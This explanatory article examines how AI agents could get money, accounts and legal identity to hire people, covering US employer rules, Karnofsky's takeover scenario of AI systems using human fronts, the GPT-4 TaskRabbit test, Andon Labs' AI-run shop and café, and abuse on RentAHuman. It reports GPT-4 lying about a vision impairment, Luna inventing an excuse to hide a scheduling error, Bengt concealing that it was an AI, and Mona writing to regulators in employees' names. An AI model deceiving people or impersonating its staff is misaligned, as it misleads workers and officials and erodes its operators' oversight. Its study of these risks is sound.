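# How an AI system could obtain money, accounts and legal identity to act as an employer

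## What does anyone need in order to hire and pay a worker?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, email or a payment account. Its operator is the person or company that runs it, and it normally acts in the operator's name. An agent can write a job advert, compare applicants and send instructions. There is still a lot it can't do. It can't assemble furniture, for example, and some websites try to admit only human visitors. An agent could get around many of these limits if it could pay people, but to pay them it would need the same things as any human employer.

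To hire and pay a worker, a payer needs money, a way to send it, such as a card, a bank transfer or a cryptocurrency account, and a name that the worker and any intermediaries will accept. If the worker joins the payer's staff, the payer must also register as an employer. This registration isn't needed to hire a contractor, who does a task or service for pay without joining the staff.

An employer needs a name partly for legal reasons. A legal person is a human or an organisation that the law lets own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A shopkeeper is a legal person, and so is the company she sets up to run her shop. Software is neither a human nor an organisation, so when an agent hires somebody, the contract and the debt have to belong to someone else, or possibly to nobody.

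### A 500-dollar assembly job

When a customer in the United States books a contractor through an online platform to assemble some furniture for 500 dollars, the worker wants an address, a time, a description of the job and some confidence of being paid. The platform requires the customer to have an account and a means of payment. The bank that issued the customer's card has already asked its own questions, when the customer opened an account with the bank. They were part of its know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which banks and payment firms use to establish who their customers are, both at opening and afterwards. The platform may add its own checks, but it can rely on the bank's, and the worker can rely on both.

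A customer who is not running a business does not have to file a return reporting payments to a worker, according to *10 or more returns*, guidance from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax office. A business that pays a contractor directly, say by bank transfer, must report the payments on Form 1099-NEC once they reach a threshold. For payments made in 2026 the threshold is 2,000 dollars, up from 600 dollars the year before, and it will be adjusted for inflation from 2027, according to the IRS's guide for employers, *Publication 15* (2026). A business paying the same contractor 500 dollars per job would now have to file the form after four jobs in a year, rather than two.

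To fill in the form, the business needs the contractor's tax number, which it normally collects on a Form W-9. If the contractor does not supply the number, the business may have to withhold 24 per cent of the pay for the IRS. When a business pays by card or through a platform, the payment processor files a Form 1099-K and the business files no form, as the tax-filing firm TaxBandits explains in *Form 1099-NEC Instructions for 2026 Tax Year*. So for a single job on a platform, the strictest identity check on the payer is usually the one the bank did long before.

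### A full-time shop assistant

Suppose the same customer opens a shop and hires an assistant for 40 hours a week at 20 dollars an hour, or 800 dollars a week. The platform is now only a job board that carries the advert, and the bank is dealing with a business. The assistant wants a steady wage and someone who is responsible for paying it. The government requires much more from the shop owner than it did from the furniture customer.

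The shop needs an employer identification number (EIN), the tax number that the IRS gives to a business. Without a valid EIN, the IRS will not process an electronic return or payment. The shop must then check that the assistant may legally work in the country. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2025), the employer or someone acting for it must examine the assistant's identity and work documents within three business days of the hire, either physically or by an alternative procedure that the government has authorised. Whoever examines them must sign a statement on Form I-9 under penalty of perjury. The regulation allows the employer's "agent" to do this, in the old legal sense of someone who acts for another. Software could fill in the form, but a signature under penalty of perjury has force only if there is somebody to prosecute.

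After that, the duties recur. The shop reports the new hire to a state registry and asks the assistant for a Form W-4, which sets how much income tax to withhold. Each payday it withholds that tax and the assistant's share of social security tax (6.2 per cent) and Medicare tax (1.45 per cent). On wages of 800 dollars, the assistant's share of those two taxes is 61.20 dollars, and the shop owes the same amount itself. It deposits all these taxes electronically, usually monthly or twice a week, files a return each quarter, and sends a wage statement and an unemployment tax return once a year. It must file the quarterly return even if it paid no wages, unless it is a seasonal business or has already filed a final return.

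A payroll firm can do most of this, though the IRS holds the employer responsible if the firm fails to. The main exception is a certified professional employer organisation, which the IRS generally treats as the employer for the wages it pays. Using one shifts much of the burden, but the organisation still needs a client it can contract with.

A payer without legal identity cannot avoid these requirements just by calling the worker a contractor. For the work-eligibility rules, the Code of Federal Regulations describes an independent contractor as someone who runs an independent business, works by their own means and methods, and is "subject to control only as to results". Officials look at such things as who supplies the tools, who sets the hours and whether the worker has other clients.

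Federal wage law has its own test. The Department of Labor (2026) announced a final rule, effective 22 January 2027, with two core factors, which are how much control the payer has over the work and whether the worker can make a profit or a loss through initiative or investment. Actual practice matters more than the contract's wording, and the rule does not change tax or state law. Under either test, the furniture assembler, who has his own tools and several customers, looks like a contractor. A shop assistant who works the counter at hours the shop sets looks like an employee, and probably still would if an AI agent drew up the rota.

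For an AI agent, the kind of work matters as much as the amount of money. Paying someone for a one-off errand requires little more than a working account, but a permanent employer has obligations to the state for as long as the job lasts.

### In whose name does the agent act?

Suppose the shop belongs to a limited liability company (LLC), a US company form whose owners, called members, are not personally liable for its debts. A bank that takes on the LLC may want to know its beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls the company, even if its papers name someone else. Often this is the shopkeeper. But suppose the papers name her retired neighbour, who signs whatever arrives while somebody else chooses the staff and spends the takings. The neighbour is then a front, a person or company whose name is used for something that another party decides and controls. She can pass an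 identity check with her own passport, but it is harder to find out who makes the decisions.

That "somebody else" could be an AI agent. Three arrangements are possible, and the checks bear on them quite differently.

- (a) *The operator's name.* The agent decides whom to hire and what to pay, but acts in its operator's name and on its operator's account. The operator owes the wages and can overrule the agent or cut off the money. The shop and the café that companies have since put under AI management are of this kind.
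- (b) *A lent name.* A human knowingly lends a name to an agent that keeps control. The human signs, and is a front.
- (c) *No consent.* The agent hires and pays without its operator's consent, perhaps with the operator's own card, perhaps with money from somewhere else.

These arrangements can look identical to the worker, who in each case sees a name, a set of instructions and a payment that clears. The difference between the operator's name and a lent name is also less clear than the list suggests. An operator who never checks what the agent spends, and would not refuse any of it, is close to being a front. The distinction depends on whether the human could stop the agent and ever would. An agent acting without consent could also use a lent name if someone other than its operator were willing to provide one.

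### Why the question arose

Interest in this subject came out of a debate about whether AI systems could overpower humanity. A natural objection was that software has no body. Holden Karnofsky answered it in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes. The podcast Clearer Thinking introduces him as a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and now a member of Anthropic's technical staff.

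Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems want to attack people, that they coordinate, and that each is only about as capable as a skilled human working remotely. Using figures adapted from a report by Ajeya Cotra on the computing power that human-level AI might need, he assumes that training such a system takes 10<sup>30</sup> operations and that running one copy takes 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run copies for a total of 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each. He argues that a population of that size could earn money through research and trading and use it to run still more copies.

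Karnofsky argues that AI systems without bodies could operate robots remotely or recruit human allies through deception, threats or honest promises of reward. These allies would lend their names on a large scale, renting servers and acquiring property on the systems' behalf. Because humans would officially own the property, the authorities could find the danger very hard to detect. He adds in a footnote that the systems might not need allies for every transaction, since an AI system could digitally sign an agreement itself and send the funds from a bank account or in cryptocurrency.

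Karnofsky calls the scenario "necessarily speculative", and for the present subject its weakest point is the footnote, which takes the bank account for granted. Somebody has to open one, and a digital signature binds no one unless a legal person stands behind it. The argument also assumes more human loyalty than it needs. Karnofsky's allies know, or partly know, whom they serve, but a furniture assembler does a job for a stranger at the going rate, and the same could be true of a courier or a laboratory technician. If paid strangers can supply the physical work and skills an agent lacks, it would need only a few loyal humans, to provide its accounts and legal identity.

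### The TaskRabbit test

The best-known early test of an AI system hiring people took place before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI had given early versions of the model to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tested whether it could copy itself and acquire resources without human direction. ARC put GPT-4 in a program that let it run code and reason in steps. One of the model's tasks was to get people to do simple jobs through TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for errands and household work.

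The system card, the safety document in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), briefly describes how the model messaged a TaskRabbit worker for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to tell human visitors from software. The worker asked, with a laugh, whether it was a robot. The model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was, and replied that it had a vision impairment. The worker then supplied the answer. Readers could easily conclude from this account that GPT-4 came up with the idea of hiring a human and carried it out alone.

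ARC Evals' fuller account, *The TaskRabbit example*, corrects that impression on several points. The prompt told the model to hire a human to open an account for it at a CAPTCHA-solving service. The evaluators also supplied the TaskRabbit account, a phone number, an email address, the fake name Mary Brown and the details of a debit card with a $250 balance. The model had no working browser, so a researcher typed and clicked as it instructed, with some leniency where a command was unclear, and described the resulting pages to it in text.

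Within those limits, GPT-4 wrote the advert, offered 20 dollars and chose a worker from the list. The worker opened the account about a quarter of an hour after his first message. When the model tried to log in, it met another CAPTCHA and proposed giving it to a second copy of itself, which would have been no better at solving it. The researcher deleted that reasoning and wrote a replacement pointing out that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The model then sent the worker a screenshot. His answer led only to a second puzzle, and he then asked his question. The transcript marks both the decision to lie and the lie itself as the model's own text, though the worker had been calling it Mary from the start. He solved the second puzzle too. The model gave him five stars and chose a 10 per cent tip on a bill of 28.64 dollars. By the time it submitted his answer, the CAPTCHA had timed out, and the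 researcher ended the test.

The worker was hired, but the errand failed. The episode offers some evidence about workers, though it is only a single case in which a man took instructions from a language model, grew suspicious, accepted a poor excuse and carried on. It is much weaker evidence that a model could set itself up as a payer, because the evaluators supplied the money, channel and name, and a contractor's errand needed no registered employer. Of the three arrangements, it is closest to using the operator's name, except that the name was false. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* says ARC found the versions it tested "ineffective" at replicating and acquiring resources on their own, but adds that ARC had neither the final model nor the chance to train it further for the task. In later tests, ARC Evals stopped helping agents that got stuck and stepped in only to get past a model's refusals.

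## What happened when AI systems were put in charge of hiring?

In 2026 Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, let three AI agents hire people. An office agent called Bengt found a man to assemble a gym. Luna, which manages a shop in San Francisco, recruited two full-time assistants, and Mona recruited staff for a café in Stockholm. These agents could browse, telephone and make payments on their own, whereas GPT-4 had needed a researcher to type and click for it in the TaskRabbit test.

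Andon Labs is a company that tests AI systems. In *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview, its founders Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund say they began with tests of dangerous capabilities, with Anthropic as an early customer. They then built a simulated vending-machine business for AI models to run, followed by a real one in Anthropic's office, called Project Vend. Anthropic acknowledges that the AI shopkeeper in Project Vend lost money. At the shop and the café, Andon Labs put the same kind of agent in charge of a payroll.

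Nearly all the evidence about these trials comes from Andon Labs, which benefits from the attention. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, an article for the local news site SFist, writes that the shop has no clear purpose except to market the firm. This is a reason to be cautious about the company's claims of how little its own people did. Its stories of failure are easier to believe because some outsiders ran into the failures too, although funny failures also bring the company good publicity.

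### Bengt and the gym on the roof

Bengt had an email account, a phone number, a camera, a computer with internet access and permission to spend money without a fixed limit. Petersson says the staff watched it closely. They once told it to make either 100 or 1,000 dollars (Backlund could not remember which), and it signed up to TaskRabbit as both a worker and a customer to profit from the difference in prices. It also opened a design studio and tried to sell simple images for 100 dollars each. Petersson did not think any of this was valuable to anyone.

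Bengt's next job was to find someone to assemble equipment Andon Labs had bought for a small gym on the office roof. According to ProgKids' *How AI controls people (and so can you)*, which retells the company's account, Bengt first tried TaskRabbit and got eight rejections. The team later read the messages and found nothing that would obviously put a worker off. Bengt had not mentioned that it was an AI. It then went to Yelp, a directory of local businesses, and found a man named Vadim. Both sites are meant for human customers, unlike RentAHuman, a marketplace that invites AI agents to hire people.

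Bengt phoned Vadim to settle the details, gave him instructions and followed his progress through a camera on the roof. It paid him ten times the minimum wage and left him a good review. When Andon Labs called him later, Vadim said he had already guessed that Bengt was an AI because it "sounded like a bot", which he found funny. According to the company's own post, *Towards a happy future with AI employers*, booking was easy, payment was fast and he had no complaints.

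So an agent with a phone and a means of payment can get a physical job done from start to finish, which GPT-4 could not do even with help. Vadim also suspected that he was dealing with a robot but, unlike the TaskRabbit worker, he carried on without needing to be lied to. Two men are a small sample, and most people would overlook an odd phone call for ten times the minimum wage. But if many workers feel as Vadim did, their suspicion will not do much to stop an AI from hiring them, at least for one-off jobs where they get paid.

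The trial was also a weak test of pay, because Bengt was spending somebody else's money with no fixed limit and had little reason to bargain. An agent that had to cover wages from its own earnings could not pay so generously for long.

Bengt also tried paying people in goods. Andon Labs asked it to train a face-recognition model on the staff, and it needed them to stand in front of the camera. Apparently without anyone suggesting it, Bengt used the fact that it had a shopping account and offered to buy them things on Amazon if they did.

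### Two hires in San Francisco

Luna had the larger task of opening a shop and making a profit. Andon Labs leased a space for it in the Cow Hollow district for three years at $7,500 a month, and gave Luna $100,000 and a company card, as Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports. Luna also had internet access, an email address, a phone line and a view through the security cameras, and it talks to the staff through Slack, a workplace messaging service.

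Luna runs on one of Anthropic's Claude models, but accounts differ on which one. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* names Claude Sonnet 4.6, while The Star's *A real-life Terminator*, reprinted from Inc. magazine, names Claude Opus 4.8. Both articles date from August 2026, so one of them may be describing an earlier set-up.

Within five minutes, Luna had opened profiles on LinkedIn, Indeed and Craigslist, written a job description, uploaded the company's articles of incorporation and published its adverts, according to Claw Times, a small site that cites Andon Labs' launch post. Articles of incorporation are the papers that create a company, so the job sites could see from them that a real business was advertising. Luna could upload them because Andon Labs already had them.

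More than a hundred people applied, and Luna interviewed some of them over Google Meet with its camera off. Claw Times, citing NBC News, puts the number interviewed at about twenty. The Next Web reports that some received an offer after a single call of five to fifteen minutes. Petersson told Good Morning America that some offers came after about three minutes, and that at other times Luna was very selective. It turned down applicants with computer science backgrounds because they had never worked in retail. The founders thought some of these people would have suited the job, but say they watched without intervening. Luna ended up with two full-time assistants.

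Luna also hired contractors to fit out the shop. It found painters through Yelp, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. In one attempt, it picked a painter in Afghanistan. The Next Web suspects that Luna got stuck near the top of an alphabetical location menu on Yelp. That explanation is consistent with Andon Labs' launch post, quoted in Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*, which also describes Luna looking for painters on Yelp.

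### Running the shop

Luna was much worse at managing staff day to day than at hiring them. The day after the opening, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. It later told a customer that the shop closed at weekends to give the team a rest. Backlund explains that Luna had stopped using its scheduling tool and was keeping the rota in its own notes, which became a mess. When it checked the tool, it found that it had scheduled people for the weekend. Luna seems to have made up the explanation about rest to hide its confusion.

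It also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 left over on sale.

John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work on digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess hospital, went to the shop in June and tried to buy something. Customers order by picking up a telephone and talking to Luna, but Luna was offline. The assistant on duty could not accept cash, a card or any payment app, because nobody had authorised it. A human manager can also be out of reach, but in most shops the assistant can still take payment. The visitors then spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna, which included broken payment links and contradictory instructions. The mugs they had bought arrived broken.

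The shop has not made a profit. It lost about 13,000 dollars in its early weeks, according to bzh.life, and Luna estimated that it would break even at about 500 dollars a day. If Luna meant sales, this was optimistic, because sales would come to about 15,000 dollars a month and half of that would go to rent. Two full-time assistants at 20 dollars an hour, the wage in the earlier shop assistant example, would cost nearly 7,000 dollars more, leaving almost nothing for stock.

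By August the balance had fallen from 100,000 to 61,200 dollars, according to Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. Four or five months of rent alone come to between 30,000 and 37,500 dollars, so either sales covered nearly everything else, including two salaries, or Andon Labs pays some of the costs from other funds. The second seems more likely because the company employs the staff itself. In that case, the shop has lost more money than the drop in the balance.

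### Seventeen late arrivals

In mid-August Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to fire an employee who had been late to 17 of 23 shifts. Under an attendance policy Luna had written months before, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. If the lateness was unexcused and evenly spread, the employee would have been due a written warning by about the fourth shift.

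Luna did not apply the policy because the handbook had, in the company's word, "disappeared" from its memory. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so an agent that works for months has to store its rules and look them up again. Luna gave the employee warnings and extra training but did nothing that affected the contract.

Andon Labs then asked Luna to search its memory for the rules and to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Ynet reports that Luna first proposed a formal warning and then recommended that the company and the employee part ways. Humans at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

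The company believes this is the first time an AI boss has fired a human employee, though it concedes that it had to remind Luna to act. "Fired" overstates Luna's role. Luna contributed the original rule and judged the case once the company drew its attention to it, but it did not notice the problem in time and could not end the contract. By asking whether the employee was really the right fit, the company may also have hinted at the answer it wanted.

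Andon Labs also replayed the case with other models. According to The Star, it found that the most advanced ones would have reached the same verdict and that weaker ones would have hesitated more. If the replays included the same leading question, they show only that strong models agree with a hint from the owner, not that a model would have raised the matter on its own. The Next Web makes the broader point that every important decision by Luna so far has followed a prompt from a human.

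Petersson thinks Luna was too soft, because a human boss would have dismissed the employee much sooner. But he also says developers are training models to pursue goals more ruthlessly, and he worries that people may not want to live in a world where such models can fire them. The trial offers little evidence for or against that worry, since Luna's main failing was forgetfulness.

### Mona's café

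Andon Labs leased a café in Stockholm, gave an AI agent called Mona some starting capital, and told it to run the café at a profit. The company had considered San Francisco, but permits there would have taken about four months, compared with two weeks in Stockholm. It also wanted to know whether a model trained mostly on English text could handle another country's bureaucracy and manage perishable food.

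The café opened in mid-April. Later that month, Mona was running on Google's Gemini, according to Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). Business Today's *Meet Mona the AI running a real cafe in Stockholm* (2026) reports that Mona starts up about every half hour, reads its messages, makes decisions and stops again. It is therefore usually inactive when a customer walks in.

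Fortune (2026) reports that the agent advertised for a barista, read the CVs, held phone interviews and made the offers, all without human help. Luna did much the same. The two agents ran on models from different companies and recruited staff in different countries, so Luna's success is less likely to have been specific to one model or labour market. However, the same firm built the tools for both agents, so the trials are not independent.

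Mona handled supplies less well. It bought a large quantity of tomatoes two weeks before the opening, and they rotted. In the first week it ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested cooking the eggs in the high-speed oven. Someone pointed out that they would probably explode. To avoid more spoiled tomatoes, it then ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a shelf in view of customers and called it the "Hall of Shame".

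The café took 44,000 Swedish kronor (about 4,660 dollars) in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. In May, Associated Press' *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026) put total sales at a little over 5,700 dollars and reported that less than 5,000 dollars of the original budget remained. These figures do not support Business Today's description of the café as "reportedly profitable" at the end of April. Much of the spending was probably on one-time setup, but little money was left for further mistakes.

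### Telling people that the employer is an AI

Bengt did not tell Vadim that it was an AI or that it was watching him. Andon Labs called these omissions mistakes and said it would make sure Bengt disclosed both facts next time. Andon Labs also noted that Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, the document that sets out how the model should behave, did not cover Claude as an employer.

Accounts differ on how readily Luna disclosed that it was an AI. Claw Times reports that it did so only when asked directly. Mediafax's Romanian report *Experiment. Pe o stradă din San Francisco a fost deschis primul magazin* says the two people Luna hired knew from the start of the conversation that their boss would be an AI. Good Morning America quotes Andon Labs as saying that Luna disclosed its identity "when directly asked, but didn't always lead with it".

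These accounts can all be true. The job advert did not mention an AI. Some applicants learned early that Luna was an AI, and others learned only when they asked or made a comment that prompted Luna to tell them. One politely remarked that he could not see the interviewer's face because her camera was off, and Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. Backlund says the two people who took the jobs were fully aware that Luna was an AI.

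Luna said it left the AI out of the advert because mentioning it "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants" before they had read about the role. Running two adverts, only one of which mentioned the AI, would have tested this prediction. It is also a poor justification, because if the fact would deter good applicants, they have a reason to want to know it before they spend time applying.

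The omission can also make an honest employer look dishonest. Moneywise reports that Felix Johnson, one of the two people Luna hired, was wary because of AI scams. A real company was behind his job offer, but he had reason to be wary, since an interviewer who hides its face and offers a job within minutes looks much like a fraud.

How much workers mind may also depend on how long the job lasts. Vadim dealt with Bengt for one job and was amused. Employees who worked under Luna called reporting to an algorithm "nauseating" and "disgusting", according to Ynet. A gig worker is used to taking instructions from an app and the job soon ends, while a shop assistant has to ask the agent for shifts every week.

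The staff at least had the chance to say no. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, the software developer Willison (2026) finds the experiments interesting but objects to research that wastes the time of people who never opted in. Mona had sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" when trying to undo its own mistaken orders. It had also applied to the Stockholm police for permission for outdoor seating with a sketch of a street it had never seen, which the police sent back for revision.

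Willison's objection is stronger for the officials than for the suppliers. A supplier can drop a bad customer or charge for the trouble, and some may be glad of the order. A permit office has to deal with whatever arrives, at public expense. Worse, PYMNTS reports that Mona wrote to city regulators in the names of two employees. They had agreed to work for an AI, but not to have it sign letters as them, and an official who relied on such an email would have been deceived about who sent it.

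The founders of Andon Labs defend its trials by saying they believe AI employers are coming regardless, and they would rather run the first ones themselves while "monitoring every interaction", according to a post quoted by Observer. Hanna Petersson, a member of its technical staff, told the news agency AFP that the company wanted to see what ethical questions arise before AI employers become common (The Express Tribune, 2026).

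This is a fair argument for running a café with an AI manager and a human safety net, but it does not answer Willison, because it gives no reason to keep the police or the egg supplier from knowing they were dealing with an AI. Every email could have ended with a line identifying the sender as an AI system and naming a human to call. That might have changed how people treated Mona, but their reaction would also have been worth studying. Close monitoring also did not stop emails from going out in the employees' names.

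### Who signed?

Petersson told USA Today that, apart from the lease, Luna had "full autonomy". Moneywise, which quotes him, adds that Andon Labs' operations team still approves significant purchases. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market blog post in Luna's name, says that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and turns to "the Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. A language model's description of its own independence is weak evidence, but this one fits the other reports. The agents had a lot of freedom within an arrangement that humans had set up and could stop.

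The table divides the work by who did it. Where it names only one city, the reports cover only that business.

| Step | The agent's part | The humans' part |
|---|---|---|
| Lease | None | Andon Labs signed both leases |
| Company papers | Luna uploaded existing articles of incorporation to job sites | Andon Labs supplied the company |
| Recruitment | Luna and Mona advertised, interviewed and chose | The founders watched Luna's hiring without intervening |
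| Employment contract (San Francisco) | Luna made the offers | Andon Labs is the legal employer |
| Payroll (San Francisco) | Luna sets and cancels shifts | Andon Labs guarantees the pay and sorts out pay for cancelled shifts |
| Permits, San Francisco | None reported | Andon Labs obtained them |
| Permits, Stockholm | Mona filed food-licence and tax-registration papers and applied for outdoor seating | The police asked for a new sketch |
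| Electronic identification (BankID) | Mona used a police service that did not ask for it | A step that does ask for it needs a person who holds one |
| Dismissal (San Francisco) | Luna recommended it when prompted | Andon Labs reviewed it and carried it out |

BankID is the electronic identification that Swedish banks issue to individuals for logging in to public services and signing documents. An AI agent cannot hold a BankID because it is not an individual. Mona could submit the outdoor seating application because the police service did not require one. Officials reviewed the application closely enough to notice that the sketch was poor, but the service did not establish who or what had sent it. Skipping that check may be reasonable for a few tables on a pavement, since the permit would go to a business whose address the police know.

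Mona's other filings are less of an exception than they look. Accountants routinely complete food-licence forms and tax registrations for clients as clerical work, and the obligations still fall on the business. Of the three arrangements set out earlier, Luna and Mona used the one in which the AI acts in the operator's name, except for Mona's emails in the names of its staff.

Andon Labs also provided the money, including Luna's 100,000 dollars and card and Bengt's spending money. The one possible exception is a loan, which Luna applied for according to bzh.life and received according to Mediafax. If Luna did get the loan, the lender presumably lent to a company with a lease, 100,000 dollars in starting funds and human owners. Luna may have written a persuasive application, but it would not owe the debt itself.

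The trials are good evidence that current AI agents can recruit. The agents found applicants and contractors, judged them well enough to fill the posts, gave instructions and arranged for people to be paid. The evidence that they can manage is weaker, because Luna and Mona kept losing track of rotas, rules and stock, and the people around them made up for it. The trials hardly test whether an agent could obtain money or a legal identity, because Andon Labs provided both before the agents began.

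Bengt's hiring of Vadim comes closest to something an agent could do without such a company. Vadim needed a phone call, an address and a payment that cleared, and he never asked who would be liable if the payment failed. Luna's assistants have a legal employer and guaranteed pay, and Andon Labs says it arranged this so that nobody's livelihood would depend on an AI's judgement alone. Petersson has said it would be "pretty insane" to wake up one day and find that Luna had opened a second shop. Luna could probably find the premises and interview the staff, but as things stand, somebody at Andon Labs would have to sign the lease.

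## Can an AI system hire through an online marketplace?

Andon Labs' agent Bengt had to find its gym assembler in a directory, phone him, explain the job and pay him. An online labour marketplace handles much of this. It lists people who want work, carries messages between them and the client, and often holds the pay in escrow until the worker has done the job. A worker who knows nothing about the client may still accept, because the marketplace already has the money.

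An online marketplace suits an AI agent because a worker who trusts the marketplace has less reason to ask who the client is. The agent still needs an account and a means of payment. Krook (2026) writes in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an agent can message workers, fill in forms and make the final payment on freelance sites such as Fiverr and Upwork, but only after a user has given it card details or a login. The agent then appears to be whoever opened the account.

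Older marketplaces have rules for clients, but many of these rules concern what the client asks for, not whether the client is human. For example, the *Acceptable Use Policy* of Amazon Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for small online tasks, forbids clients to collect workers' personal information, generate referral traffic or send spam. An AI agent could ask workers to label photographs of dogs without breaking any of these rules, but neither an agent nor a human could ask for workers' phone numbers.

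### A job on RentAHuman

RentAHuman openly invites AI agents to use its marketplace. The software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched it in early February 2026, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). Agents can connect through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that lets one program use another, or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking AI models to outside tools.

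Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp* reproduces the platform's manual, which gives the example of an agent hiring someone to collect a parcel from the post office. To get an account, the agent can register by itself with only a name and an email address, or it can generate a code that a human operator enters to link the two. It can then search for workers by skill and price and write to one, or post the job and wait for applications. The parcel job pays 35 dollars for an estimated hour of work, and the worker must have valid ID to collect the parcel.

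When an agent hires someone directly from a standard account, the platform sends it a link to a checkout page run by the payment firm Stripe, where the operator pays the money into escrow. The worker does the job and sends a photograph as proof, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. When the agent confirms the work, the platform releases the pay. If the agent does nothing, the platform pays the worker automatically. In one of the manual's examples, this happens two days after the deadline. An agent that finds the work unsatisfactory can open a dispute, which freezes the money until an administrator decides. Enterprise accounts skip the checkout page and pay after the work is completed.

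An agent can therefore open a marketplace account alone, but it normally needs someone else to fund the account. If the operator pays by card, the platform can rely on the bank's identity check, as in the furniture job. An agent can check whether its account is verified and what it permits, so an account the agent registered itself probably allows less.

An operator can hand an agent control of payments in advance. Sazabi's *RentAHuman*, a guide for customers connecting the firm's agent to the platform, states that the account's key "can hire workers and trigger payments". The firm advises customers to keep the connection read-only unless they intend the agent to act.

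An agent might also be able to pay without anybody's card if it already held stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies whose issuers promise to keep them worth a fixed sum, usually one US dollar. At launch, The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* reported that workers received stablecoins. Gizchina's *AI agents are now hiring humans for physical tasks* reported that the platform accepted only cryptocurrency. By July, API Evangelist's *Rentahuman* (2026) listed both cards and a stablecoin called USDC as ways to fund the escrow.

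The platform gives each agent an ID derived from the public key in a pair of linked cryptographic keys, and nobody without the matching secret key can pose as that agent. The keys can prove that two messages come from the same source, but not who that source is, and one agent can create several such identities. Workers face a stricter check in at least one respect. In JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent, and the Law Isn’t Ready*, an Iranian lawyer writes of trying to sign up from Iran and being told by the platform that its jobs were not available there.

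### Who posts the listings?

The most detailed evidence about the platform comes from *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026). The researchers downloaded all 303 active public listings on 20 February 2026, about two weeks after the launch. An identifier in each record showed how the poster had connected. People or programs using the website had posted 204 of the listings. Another 52 came through the API and 47 through MCP, so 99 listings (32.7 per cent) came through what the researchers call programmatic channels.

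This does not mean that AI agents posted a third of the jobs. A person with a short script can use the API, and a person may approve every step that an MCP program takes. The count can also miss software that operates a browser, because it looks like an ordinary website user. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that the 99 listings are a minimum for posting by software, but it is possible that very few of them came from an agent acting on its own.

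The researchers found several further signs of automation. In the programmatic group, 42 per cent of consecutive listings came less than a minute apart, compared with 17 per cent on the website. The busiest MCP account posted 20 listings with a typical gap of 28 seconds. Many titles were nearly identical, and some listings included an address where workers were to send their results for software to collect. One poster gave the address that every computer uses for itself. The researchers plausibly took this as a sign that a program was running on the poster's machine, but a worker who used the address would have reached only the worker's own computer.

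All this is good evidence of automation, which is much easier to achieve than autonomy. A simple script could post 20 listings in ten minutes.

Individual listings also don't show whether an agent or its owner decided to hire. An MCP account called Bubo Dangerson offered 90 dollars for the design of a robot shell, including screw positions and camera holes, and explained, "I need a body." The agent may have thought of this itself, or its owner may have suggested it as a joke. Another agent, Clawdia, advertised for someone to hand a man a cold Pepsi outside a club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. Mehta and Deshkumar saw no sign that a human had reviewed the request. But the advert, which Krook quotes, begins "My human David needs someone to meet him today", so David probably knew about the delivery in advance.

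Workers have even less information about whether a poster is an AI. The platform's records include a field for the type of poster, but it was set to "human" for 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 from programmatic channels.

### Abuse and screening

Two coders independently judged whether each listing was relevant to security, then sorted the relevant ones into six classes of abuse: account fraud, impersonation, information-gathering, social media manipulation, getting round login checks and referral fraud. If they still disagreed after discussion, they treated the listing as harmless.

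Mehta and Deshkumar report a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 for the first step. This score measures agreement between two coders, corrected for chance, and equals 1 when they always agree. But they also report that the coders disagreed on 24 of the 303 listings, which is too many for a kappa of 0.86. If the coders judged about one listing in six to be relevant, 24 disagreements would give a kappa of roughly 0.7, which is still reasonable agreement but lower than reported.

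The coders also applied some labels loosely. Information-gathering was the largest class, with 12 listings, but seven of these came from one account that wanted people to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. They counted the Pepsi delivery as security-relevant too. Somebody could put the same methods to worse use, as the researchers fear, but phoning a library is not itself abuse. Other listings are more clearly abusive, such as one offering 60 dollars an hour to pose as someone else in interviews and daily work meetings.

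The median pay was $25 per worker, excluding two joke listings of about a million dollars each. The paper's abstract presents this as the price of abusive work, but the figure covers every kind of listing. Most of the abusive jobs were in classes with median pay between $1 and $13.

The researchers then wrote seven simple rules to screen listings for signs such as suspicious wording, requests to move the conversation off the platform, and large numbers of places at low pay. The rules flagged 52 listings, or 17.2 per cent of the total. According to the paper, 51 of these were abusive and one was a false positive.

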